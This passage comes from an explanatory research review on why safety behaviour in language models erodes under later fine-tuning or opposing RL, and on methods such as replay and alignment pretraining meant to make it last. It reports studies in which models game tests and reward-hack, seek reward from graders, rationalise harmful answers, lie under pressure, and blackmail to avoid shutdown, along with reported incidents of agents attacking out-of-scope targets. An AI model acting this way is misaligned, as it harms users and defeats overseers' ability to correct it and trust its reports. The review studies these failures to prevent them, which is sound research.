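A similar caution applies to the experiment that copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the refusal's lead over compliance, but only the network's output step follows that layer, so this carries over nearly everything the safe model had computed. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means the fine-tuned model's later layers changed the result.

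Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a minority of examples do the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. They fine-tuned Llama on different sets of 100 Alpaca examples. The model gave unsafe replies 76.2% of the time after training on random examples, and 52.7% or 66.7% of the time after training on those with the least conflict, depending on how conflict was measured. Conflict at the start of training therefore makes the damage worse, but avoiding it doesn't prevent the damage. Springer and colleagues' account predicts this, but so does any account in which general drift is enough to break refusals.

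In Guo and colleagues' recovery tests, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe replies back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Beginning the reply with an apology cut unsafe replies from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. Guo and colleagues studied models trained for safety with SFT or DPO, and they note that refusals trained with PPO may be more or less durable.

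Neither account requires the model to be pulled back towards pre-training. In Springer and colleagues' theory, moving along a sensitive direction makes the model less safe, whether or not it also brings the model closer to the base model. In Guo and colleagues' account, a small disturbance near the output is enough to make the model less safe.

### Replaying safety data

Since a few safety examples can repair the damage afterwards, it makes sense to include some during fine-tuning. Researchers call this replay. The most reliable version in Alssum and colleagues' comparison, dark experience replay, stores harmful prompts together with the raw token scores that the safe model gave for its replies. It then minimises

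$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_\theta(x)-z_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $z_\theta(x)$ are the current model's token scores for a stored prompt $x$, $z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ are the stored ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. As with InstructGPT's pre-training term, the old objective acts on the weights at the same time as the new one. The stored prompts numbered only 5% of the task examples, or 250 for mathematics.

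The table compares replay with other ways of protecting earlier learning, for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on mathematics.

| Method | Unsafe replies | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Remove the part of an update that raises the loss on safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Keep final activations close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
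| Penalise changes to weights important for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

Protecting individual weights was by far the least effective method. Freezing safety-critical weights had also worked poorly in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The methods that worked checked what the model computes and allowed training to find any weights that could do both tasks.

Replay also helped when the user's data contained harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, the model gave unsafe replies 76.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% of the time after dark experience replay. With 30% harmful data, the rates were 84.8% and 4.8%. Even with 50 stored prompts instead of 250, replay held the unsafe rate to 3.5% at 10% harmful data. Keeping the final activations close also worked at 10% harmful data, but the unsafe rate rose to 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful.

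Replay makes the model somewhat worse at the task and more likely to refuse harmless requests. In the 10% condition, the model trained with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add the replayed safety data to every job, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

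### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct claim that models are pulled back towards pre-training, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if it resists moving away from its pre-trained distribution and, when fine-tuned further, returns towards it more quickly the further it has moved.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. With a suitable code, a token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token it gives 1/4 takes two. A lower next-token loss therefore means a smaller file, and training a model on several datasets amounts to finding one compression scheme for all of them. Since a model has limited capacity, it can't capture every detail of every dataset.

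Ji and colleagues consider a very large dataset $D_1$, standing for pre-training, and a much smaller one $D_2$, standing for alignment. They then add a third dataset $D_3$, smaller still, and ask how well the model compresses the first two. They assume that in each dataset a few patterns are very common and many are rare, following a Pareto distribution. Under that assumption they derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

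where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If pre-training used 15 trillion tokens and alignment 15 million, $k$ is a million. Adding new data would then worsen the fit to the alignment data about a million times faster than the fit to the pre-training data.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them puts the same force on both, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness, so a spring that is 100 times stiffer stretches a hundredth as far. In the analogy, a dataset's size is the stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset is the stretch. Pre-training is the stiffer spring because its dataset is much larger than the one used for alignment.

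The theorem describes unequal forgetting. It doesn't show that a model pulls back towards its pre-trained state as a stretched spring would. Both derivatives are positive, so new data worsen the model's fit to both the pre-training text and the alignment data, but at very different rates. This could look like a return to pre-training if one measured only the loss of alignment.

Ji and colleagues support the claim with two experiments. To test for resistance, they divided an SFT dataset into three parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each. Then, for each pair of checkpoints, they trained each one on the other's replies. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's replies gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, training the second checkpoint on the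 first one's replies gave a loss of 0.1589, against 0.2018 for the reverse, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In a test for rebound, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but they lost their safety faster when trained on the unsafe replies and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off. The results were similar when the models learned to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

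The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). In both cases the later decline was slower.

### Returning or being overwritten

A model reverts if further training moves it back towards its pre-trained state in ways that the new data don't explain. If its replies change only to match the new data, the training has overwritten the old behaviour, whether or not the model ends up closer to its pre-trained state. The two are easy to confuse because the new data often contain replies that the base model would also have given. For example, a model trained on unsafe replies learns to give them. The base model would have given many of the same replies, but this similarity doesn't show that the model has reverted.

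The theorem can't settle the matter because it describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas ordinary fine-tuning computes no loss on the pre-training text. InstructGPT's training with the pre-training term is closer to the theorem's assumptions. Pre-training can still matter through the network it produced. If it left unsafe answers well learned and refusals only weakly learned, unsafe answers will be easy to bring back. This explanation depends on the state of the network when fine-tuning starts and doesn't require pre-training data to keep influencing the model.

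The checkpoint experiment has a further difficulty. "Backwards" there means towards an earlier stage of the same SFT run, not towards the base model. And when a model $P$ trains on text from a model $Q$, its average loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $H(Q)$, the entropy, measures how unpredictable $Q$'s text is. The backward loss could be lower because the earlier checkpoint wrote more predictable replies, or because the later one had simply had more practice on this kind of text.

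Practice could also explain some of the rebound. The safe and unsafe replies came from the same dataset, so more safe training also gave the model more practice with its prompts and format, which may have helped it learn from the unsafe replies. Larger models and those with more pre-training may also learn faster from a few examples, whatever the examples teach. Isolating a pull towards pre-training would require teaching models something that neither the aligned nor the base version does, and checking whether they learn it more slowly than unsafe replies.

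Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without any reference to the size of the pre-training data. In SFT, the gradient on each token's raw score is the model's probability for that token minus the target probability. Huang and colleagues split the resulting change in alignment into a driving force, which comes from the target, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, where aligned and unaligned replies use different words at a given position, the rebound force is

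$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^{-})^2$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an aligned and an unaligned reply, and $\tilde\pi_i^+$ and $\tilde\pi_i^-$ are the probabilities of token $i$ within each kind.

Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and otherwise complies with one of four equally common opening words. If all its refusals begin with the same word, the force is −0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or −0.875. If its refusals also begin in four equally common ways, the force is only −0.2. The force is negative because training on other text lowers the probability of the model's most common outputs. It acts only during training, and the driving force cancels it exactly if the new text matches what the model would have produced.

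On this account, a badly behaved model should be as easy to change as a well-behaved one. Huang and colleagues trained base models on misaligned replies and then on benign ones, and most of the misalignment disappeared within a few steps. They also trained models to refuse, using data that ranged from a single fixed template to refusals in many styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on narrower data lost their refusals faster, as the formula predicts, whether the later training used unsafe replies or Alpaca. Alpaca was not a fully neutral test, though, because all the models had already trained on it before learning to refuse.

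Their last experiment suggests that models do not return completely to their earlier state. They trained models to be safe, reversed this until the safety score was back near where it had started, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the original safety training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. If the models had returned completely, the length of that training would have made no difference. Huang and colleagues accept that elasticity may describe part of what happens, but not this lasting effect of the original training. They didn't measure the two forces directly, and their theory covers only SFT on limited data.

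Bach and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for reversion, because they measured how far fine-tuned models were from both the pre-trained and the aligned model.

| Model and training examples | KL, pre-trained | KL, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

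The examples that did most damage to safety also left both models closer to their pre-trained versions. On their own, these figures only show how the fine-tuned models compare with one another. Overwriting would also produce them if the base model, which had never learned to answer at length like an assistant, already gave the short answers in those examples a higher probability. The weights only slightly support reversion. In the last layer of Qwen2.5, large-gradient examples overlapped a little more than others with the line between the aligned and pre-trained weights, with a score of 0.119 against 0.104 in one component. In Llama's last layer the largest scores were 0.104 and 0.102, and the middle layers of both models showed no difference.

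A cleaner test would be to resume next-token training on plain documents after post-training. These contain no assistant turns, so training on them neither rewards nor penalises refusals. One copy of a model could train on text from its own pre-training corpus and another on unfamiliar text. If models revert, both copies should come to answer chats more like the base model, whereas if the new text merely overwrites the post-trained behaviour, they should become worse assistants in ways that depend on the text each was trained on.

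Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They pre-trained several models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens. For some of the models, about a tenth of the documents contained short first-person comments that judged the text by a written constitution. They gave all the models the same SFT, then trained them further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, apparently in instruction form rather than as plain documents. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2%.

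The models that had read the comments throughout pre-training also lost their refusals. Their scores for following the constitution and choosing well in moral dilemmas fell too, but remained higher than the other models'. Reversion could explain the difference, since these models had better values to return to, but they could also have started with a larger lead and lost only part of it during the chemistry training. The training also left the models unable to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the researchers had to supply the beginning of each answer. The chemistry material did not have to oppose refusals or single-letter answers to weaken both. Replaying a small amount of the old data was enough to keep the refusals.

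## What happens when a later reward opposes it

The chemistry training weakened refusals without favouring harmful answers. A later reward can favour harmful behaviour directly, for example when whoever controls the scores wants a model that complies, or when a programming test has a loophole that lets a model earn reward by cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) call this opposing RL in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught a model a set of rules, rewarded it for breaking them, and measured how much the earlier training protected against this.

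### A constitution and a reward for breaking it

They wrote a constitution for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights. The constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two rules made the effect of training easy to measure, because gpt-oss-20b already refused plainly harmful requests but rarely chose an American company over a foreign one, or Colby over Roquefort. The character training combined documents about the rules, example answers, and RL in which a judge checked answers against the constitution. After this training, the model almost always chose the American company and Colby.

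The constitution came in three versions. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. Results after opposing RL differed little between them, so the figures below combine all three versions.

To set up the opposing reward, the researchers rewrote harmful requests in a particular format. They then used RL to reward full answers to the rewritten requests and penalise answers to the same requests in plain form. Ordinary chat and borderline requests filled the rest of each batch. They tested the model on 313 rewritten requests that weren't in the training data and counted how many received a seriously harmful answer.

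### How quickly the refusals went

Without character training, the rate of harmful answers in the rewarded format rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With character training, it rose from at most 1.4% to 60% in the same number of steps. By step 120, the two rates were about equal. The first 60 steps included about 15,000 replies to harmful requests in the rewarded format, which is very few by the standards of current RL.

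At 60 steps, the character-trained models seem to have a lower rate of harmful answers because they started lower, not because they changed more slowly. Their rate rose from 1.4% to 60%, which multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by more than 100. The other models' rate rose from 8.1% to 82%, which multiplies the odds by about 50. The comparison is rough because these figures are shares of requests rather than probabilities for a single reply.

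A low starting rate of harmful replies can delay learning because RL reinforces only what the model writes. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. If each reply had an 8.1% chance of being harmful, about 74% of prompts would produce at least one harmful reply to reinforce, compared with about 20% if the chance were 1.4%. A model trained on the constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule wasn't specifically responsible for the delay.

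In another set of runs, Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding models for following the constitution throughout the opposing RL. This slowed the rise further, but the harmful rate still reached 65% by 120 steps. The constitution's reward covered every kind of prompt except harmful requests in the rewarded format, so a model could earn both rewards by following the constitution in general and treating that format as an exception.

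The original model learned something close to such an exception. After opposing RL, it also gave harmful answers somewhat more often in another technical format, but hardly more often to plain requests or requests set in a story. An ordinary safety test with plain requests would have missed most of the change.

### Arguing that the rule doesn't apply

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, so the later training had not simply erased the rules. The paper's title comes from one such argument, about a makeshift knife. Another model, asked about using stolen card details, concluded that the rule against serious harm allowed a crime that wasn't lethal. After the same training, the original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often treated the request as a routine technical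 problem and gave no justification.

Researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model argues towards a conclusion it is already inclined to reach. The judges saw only the final answers, so they did not reward the reasoning directly, but the update raises the probability of everything the model wrote before a high-scoring answer, including the reasoning. The character training had used examples whose reasoning considered the constitution. For a model that already reasons this way, the smallest change that earns the new reward is to keep discussing the rule but reach a different verdict. This may explain much of the gap between 92% and 34%. If so, the arguments reflect the earlier training as much as resistance to the new reward.

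Reminding the models of the constitution didn't bring the refusals back. Khursheed and colleagues tried putting it in the instructions and starting the model's reasoning with a reminder, but neither brought the harmful rate close to its earlier level. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with harmless fine-tuning, starting the reply with an apology had restored many refusals. A reminder may do less than an apology because it still leaves the model to decide whether to refuse, and opposing RL changed how it decides.

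Khursheed and colleagues cite a related 2025 result by Howe and Carroll, who trained models towards a behaviour with RL and then gave them a constitution that forbade it. Those models also produced motivated reasoning, although the constitution appeared only in their prompt. A rule in the prompt and a trained inclination to break it seem to be enough to produce such reasoning.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. During an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In another incident, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that opposing RL could be one factor. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization*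 that the investigators' observations don't establish how the agents acquired the behaviour.

### Rewards for cheating

Few developers would deliberately reward harmful answers, but many reward cheating by accident. Khursheed and colleagues therefore also trained their models on programming environments with exploitable tests. They then measured cheating on other programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, despite the rule against gaming evaluations.

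Mixing in questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating, although they made up about a quarter of the text in each training step and some concerned the rule the model was breaking. These were single questions in a conversation, while the cheating happened during long tasks with tools. The model could learn to endorse the rule in one setting and break it in the other.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own RL. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and attempted sabotage. This is emergent misalignment, caused here by a reward rather than by bad examples. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts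 then made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour.

Khursheed and colleagues saw almost no openly malicious behaviour of this kind after either type of opposing RL. Their environments came from Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), who also reported cheating without egregious misalignment when models learned it through RL alone. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, had first received information about cheating, which may have affected what cheating implied about its character. The studies also used different models, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Together they show that rewarding cheating reliably teaches it, but how much this damages the rest of the model's character varies greatly.

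### What survived outside the rewarded behaviour

Some effects of the character training lasted on tasks that the opposing reward didn't cover. School of Reward Hacks is a set of short writing tasks that reveal how a program will grade the answer, such as by counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. After RL that rewarded cheating on code, the character-trained models cheated on these tasks about half as often as the original model did after the same RL. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied under pressure more often than before, while the character-trained models' rate of lying hardly changed.

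The models mostly kept their cheese preferences, but their preference for America often faded, even in runs with no opposing reward and in runs that still rewarded the constitution. So a behaviour can fade during RL without any reward against it, as the long-document skill did in NVIDIA's midtraining. Nobody has explained why one preference lasted better than the other.

Other behaviour got worse after RL that rewarded harmful answers. In simulated workplaces where an AI agent could leak confidential documents or otherwise harm its employer, every model took harmful actions more often. The constitution had not helped much in these tests even before the opposing RL, when the original model took harmful actions 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% to 9.6% for the three character-trained models.

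These results come from one model, with one character-training run per constitution. Every stage trained low-rank adapters instead of the full weights. That probably didn't limit the opposing RL much, since very small adapters were enough for RL in other experiments, but it may have limited how much the models absorbed from the documents and examples. With more thorough character training, the trained behaviour might have lasted longer under the opposing reward.

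The rewards were also contrived. Half of the prompts in the harmful-request runs used the special format, and every programming environment in the cheating runs had a loophole. Real training would normally contain a smaller share of bad rewards, but would also last much longer.

### When good behaviour depends on the grader

As long as the reward favours good behaviour, a model that behaves well because it expects a reward looks the same as one that behaves well for other reasons. An opposing reward would tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to do this without an opposing reward, by changing what the model believes about its grader.

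Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values completing the task by any means. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used documents rather than a statement in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

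They applied this to early and late checkpoints from an RL run that improved o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before training on the documents, so learning from them that the grader favoured completion changed little. Learning that the grader favoured honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they all discussed honesty, which made it more salient.

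The training seems to have increased the influence of the grader in particular, rather than making later checkpoints respond more to documents of any kind. Højmark and colleagues tested this with documents in which different authorities had conflicting preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers.

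Beliefs about the grader also shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Khursheed and colleagues' model, by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its rewards during training.

These findings suggest another way for an opposing reward to work quickly. If a model is honest partly because it believes honesty is rewarded, later training can make it less honest just by revealing that the grader now rewards something else, without removing any disposition to be honest. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe any released model, and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues also note that reward-seeking may appear in some contexts and not others. A model might think about graders during programming tasks that resemble its RL environments but ignore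 them in ordinary conversation.

Measurement is harder still because a model may act differently when it believes it is being trained. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that sometimes reasons about this unprompted.

### Which traits RL spreads

Apollo Research, working with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed Trait Selection Decomposition to answer questions such as why training that only checks programs and sums would make a model attend to its grader. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

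A simple calculation from the KL-regularised optimum shows why variety could have this effect. Write $t = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means that the reward has changed the model more. Let $s$ be 1 for replies that have some trait and 0 for the rest, and let $p$ be the trait's current share of replies. Differentiating the optimum with respect to $t$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \mathrm{Cov}(s,r) = p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

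where $\bar r_1$ is the average reward of replies with the trait and $\bar r_0$ that of replies without it. The covariance is the same one that determined whether RL changes safety.

Under the formula, a trait can spread without causing the reward. Motivated reasoning could spread in Khursheed and colleagues' models because it tended to come before answers that scored well, even though no judge saw the reasoning. A harmful trait can spread the same way, even if no grader favours it.

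Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, how fast a trait spreads depends on how common it is in the starting model. If replies with the trait earn 0.5 more on average, $p$ grows at a rate of 0.0005 when the trait appears in one reply in a thousand, and at 0.125 when it appears in half of them, which is 250 times as fast. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates this rich-get-richer effect with its own model of how the starting point affects RL. A common good habit has an advantage over a rare bad one, unless the bad habit earns a much higher reward.

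Suppose a run has enough training to multiply the odds of any consistently rewarded strategy by 3,000. A trick that exploits one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as thinking about the grader. If that environment is the only one, both strategies gain equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the same amount of training is spread over ten environments, only a tenth of it rewards the trick, whose odds rise by a factor of 2.2, the tenth root of 3,000. Thinking about the grader helps in all ten, so its odds still rise 3,000-fold and it ends up slightly more common than the trick.

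This example assumes that a strategy learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true of real networks. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a separate toy model, that reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the RL is diverse enough.

Variety also favours doing what the user wants, because that works in most environments too. If the graders were always right, this honest strategy would earn as much as seeking reward, and RL would leave the odds between them unchanged. If graders were wrong in 5% of tasks and a reward-seeking model exploited every mistake, it would earn 0.05 more on average. At $t = 100$, this advantage would multiply its odds relative to the honest strategy by about 150. Occasional mistakes in the reward could therefore matter more over a long training run than the short experiments suggest.

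### How much earlier experience protects

Later rewards might do less damage if a model had learned its good behaviour from more experience. Brennan and colleagues study this in a simplified model of an agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. Each time, many copies of the agent face the same situation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that chose that action reproduce.

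Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. If every copy always chooses the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time.

An agent can learn these proportions by counting. In the simplest version, it begins as if it had seen each action rewarded once. After $n$ further rewards for the rule and $m$ for the task, it chooses the task with probability

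$$\frac{1+m}{2+n+m}$$

Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards. The table shows how often an agent breaks the rule in a training environment that rewards only the task, after it has learned from 1,000 situations in which people rewarded it for following the rule. The first results are for an agent that remembers everything, and the second are for one that remembers only its last 200 experiences.

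| Task-only experiences | Full memory | Last 200 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 50% |
| 200 | 16.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.5% |

With full memory, doubling the socialization roughly doubles the task-only training needed to reverse it. But violations become common long before the agent prefers them, which matters if a single violation can cause serious harm. With a short memory, the amount of earlier socialization has almost no effect on how much training the reversal takes.

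A language model in an ordinary RL run has no record of its earlier training except the current weights, so the short-memory case may be the better comparison. Replay lowers the level at which the short-memory agent's violation rate settles, from 99.5% without replay to 50% when half of its new experiences are replayed ones and about 10% when nine in ten are. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks suggest that retaining experience matters there too, as does the choice of training target, although the researchers don't claim that large language models work in the same way.

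Replay can protect language models more than it protects the counting agent. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, a small number of stored safety prompts prevented nearly all unsafe replies, even when some of the task data was harmful. Those prompts covered the same kind of request as the harmful data. In Khursheed and colleagues' cheating runs, constitution questions didn't help, although they made up a much larger share of training. Those questions came from a different setting.

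The counting agent and RL also learn differently from mixed rewards. If 80% of rewards favour the task, the counting agent chooses the task 80% of the time, whereas RL pushes the model towards choosing it every time, for the same reason that RL makes models overconfident. So if a model can't distinguish situations that reward the task from those that reward the rule, RL can eliminate the rule even though it is still rewarded 20% of the time.

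Giving the rule a fixed weight doesn't solve this either, because a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite weight. Suppose an agent chooses the task over the rule with probability $1/(1+e^{-(v-5)})$, where $v$ is the value of completing the task and 5 is the weight on the rule. It breaks the rule about 5% of the time when the task is worth 2 and more than 99% of the time when it is worth 10.

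Brennan and colleagues compare learned behaviour with a hard prohibition, which gives the forbidden action a probability of exactly zero. Later experience can't undo such a prohibition, even if it is mistaken. Training can't build one into a language model's weights, because the model always gives a forbidden reply some probability, and anyone who can train the model can raise that probability.

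## Attempts to make the behaviour last

Training can't make a harmful reply impossible, but it might make good behaviour harder to remove. One strategy is to describe good behaviour in the text used for next-token training, so that the model already predicts that an AI will behave well when post-training begins. Another is to reward good traits during RL, alongside the usual rewards for mathematics, code and chat. Both strategies have greatly improved models' behaviour in some tests, but the improvements don't always last through further training.

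### Text about well-behaved AIs

People have written a lot about AI systems that deceive their makers or resist being shut down, and base models learn from this writing what to expect of an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether different text would lead to different behaviour by pre-training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Two of them trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

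Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation like this and offered two actions. In one question, the model had to choose whether to design its successor to adopt its developers' goals or its own. The invented documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action.

| Pre-training text | Situations covered | Other situations |
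|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs worked better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to situations that the examples didn't cover. The effect also persisted after all four models went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these examples then picked the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

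This lead persisted after fine-tuning on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The models stayed about as well behaved as they were after post-training, with no sign of the return to pre-training behaviour that elasticity predicts. However, the safety test was also multiple-choice, so this fine-tuning gave the models some practice with its format.

Developers can apply the method to a base model that is already mostly trained. When the researchers added a tenth as many documents, all in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model picked the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread the full set throughout training.

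The documents gave no protection against harmful data. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and none resisted consistently better than the others. It is less clear why, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The paper suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it well. None of these experiments included RL.

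### Explaining the rules

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues (2026) use documents to influence what a model learns from later examples. A set of examples often fits several motives. An assistant that always recommends cream cheese, for instance, might favour affordable food or America. Li and colleagues first train the model on documents that attribute the preference to one of these motives, then fine-tune it on the examples. The model should then apply that motive to other questions.

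They also tested the method on safety, in simulated workplaces where an AI agent has a reason to harm people. In their results for Qwen2.5 32B, quoted in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the original assistant misbehaved 68% of the time. Fine-tuning on good examples lowered this to 48%, and midtraining on documents about the rules before the same fine-tuning lowered it to 5%. Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and got 67%, 48% and 3%.

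The cheese experiment was less reliable. Baines and colleagues repeated it on six models with both motives and measured whether the documents had more effect when followed by the examples than on their own. They clearly did in six of the twelve cases and marginally did in one. With Mistral's Nemo model, for instance, the extra effect was 20 percentage points for the affordability motive and about 1 point for the America motive.

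Anthropic has used similar documents on its own models. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude Opus 4 and other developers' models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute Claude's behaviour largely to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think when Claude worked as an agent, it fell back on what its pre-training text suggested an AI would do. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character.

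Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes RL runs that started from several versions of a small Claude model, some trained on the constitution documents and some not. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout.

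This is the best evidence that such documents have effects that survive RL, but that RL rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also taught. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

Their SFT experiments suggest that training on the reasons for good behaviour helps it carry over to new situations. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the test. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset did equally well, although its conversations looked nothing like the test. In these, a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant answered in line with the constitution. The quality of the answers also mattered,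 since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

Giving reasons for rules may also make them harder to evade. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. But Khursheed and colleagues' own models routinely reinterpreted rules in this way after opposing RL, whatever reasons their constitution gave.

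### After reasoning training

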